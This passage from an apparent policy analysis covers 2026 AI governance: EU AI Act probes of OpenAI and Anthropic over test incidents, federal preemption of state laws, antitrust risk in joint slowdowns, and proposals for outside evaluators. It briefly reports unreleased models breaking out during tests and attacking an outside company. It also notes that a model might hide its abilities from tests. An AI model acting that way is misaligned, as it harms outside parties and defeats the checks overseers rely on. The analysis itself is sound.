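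In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

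The companies may have a strong defence, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The break-ins happened during tests, so some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover them. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

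The exemption's wording seems to help OpenAI with only one of its two models. The more capable one was unreleased, but OpenAI had already released the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes it harder to describe as a prototype not yet on the market. The Commission could also argue that a company that can't contain its models in a test has not properly assessed the risks of the versions it sells.

Under the lawyers' broader reading, the Act would not cover an unreleased model that attacks an outside company during a test, however serious the harm. SB 53 covers internal use, but mainly by requiring companies to describe and report the risks.

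### Whether federal law will replace the state laws

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order doesn't cancel those laws, which would take Congress or the courts. SB 53 states that it doesn't apply where federal law overrides it.

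The White House asked Congress in March 2026 to override state AI laws, but proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks in their place. In June two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that would block state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In return, it would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

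Regular audits would check more than California does now, so the trade could strengthen oversight, depending on what the auditors could see and what happened after a bad result. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a weakness of this kind in a proposed federal framework that would make government testers evaluate each model before release. The testers couldn't block a release, and if they missed their deadline, for instance because they were understaffed, the company could release the model anyway.

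Congress had not overridden the state laws by early December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the November midterm results to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but sees a chance of a federal standard.

### Agreements to slow down together

Companies could also agree to slow down together. None would then fall behind its rivals, as Anthropic feared it would if it paused alone. But each company would still gain by secretly continuing, so the agreement would need a way to check that everyone was keeping it and a penalty for cheating.

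In 2026, leaders of several companies publicly supported slowing down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow waiver from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver.

An agreement between competitors to delay products is legally risky because it can look like a cartel, even if its purpose is safety. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They allege that public statements by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement.

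Public support for an idea is weak evidence of a secret deal, and Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within two days of each other that month. But even a weak lawsuit can make company lawyers nervous about safety talks. Anthropic's pause on releasing new advanced models, announced in November, carries less of this risk because the company presented it as its own decision.

In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption from antitrust law. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could, for example, state that companies may share test methods and warnings about dangerous behaviour but may not agree on release dates. Such guidance would be less useful to companies that wanted to pause together, because a joint pause is an agreement about release dates.

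An agreement also needs a limit that can be measured. Training compute is the obvious choice, since chips and data centres are hard to hide. But Kaplan's December paper attributes most of the recent growth in Claude's abilities to better algorithms, so companies could stay within a compute limit while their models kept improving. Measuring abilities directly would avoid this problem, but companies would then have to trust one another's tests. A model could score low because its company tested it carelessly or because the model hid what it could do.

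### Who should write the standards

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has argued that SB 53's lack of detailed rules may be a strength. In Gallagher's summary, Ball thinks the technology changes too fast for policymakers to know the best standards, so the people who build it should lead. Anthropic's biology tests support his view, because some of them stopped being informative within months as its models improved. A law that named those tests would have required companies to keep running them anyway.

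But this argument is about who should design the tests, while most of the disputes over the frameworks were about who applies them. OpenAI decided what its own misalignment rule meant, and xAI decided that its honesty limit didn't cover a coding model. Someone else could have made those decisions without writing any technical standards.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets". The government would set the outcomes that AI companies must achieve, and it would license and supervise competing private bodies that work out how to achieve them. For instance, the government might require that no more than a tiny share of outsiders' attempts to get dangerous biology help from a model succeed. One licensed body might check this with hired experts and another with automated attacks, and each could update its methods without waiting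 for a new law.

Companies would have an incentive to choose the most lenient body, so the government would need to spot lenient ones and revoke their licences. This would work best where failures are frequent enough to measure, as with car crashes. AI catastrophes are too rare for that, so the government would have to judge the private bodies by indirect measures such as jailbreak tests, and would need enough expertise of its own to tell whether those measures were any good.

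Gallagher points to financial accounting as a working model. In the United States, an independent nonprofit supervised by a federal regulator writes the accounting rules, rather than the companies being audited. She warns that auditing achieves little if the standards require little. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic follows its compliance framework, because in her view the company designed it to be easy to follow.

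Anthropic's June proposal combines company-written frameworks with outside checks. Each developer would hire an independent evaluator, who could publish disagreements with the company's risk assessment. The proposal also includes options that would let a government agency fine a company or block its next releases if either the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. In one version, the agency couldn't act on its own judgement of the danger, and in another it would have to persuade a court.

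Those limits would protect companies from an arbitrary regulator, but they would make the evaluator's independence crucial. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases, to keep companies from choosing a lenient one. An evaluator assigned this way would have no stake in the launch date, and its finding could give the agency grounds to stop a release.
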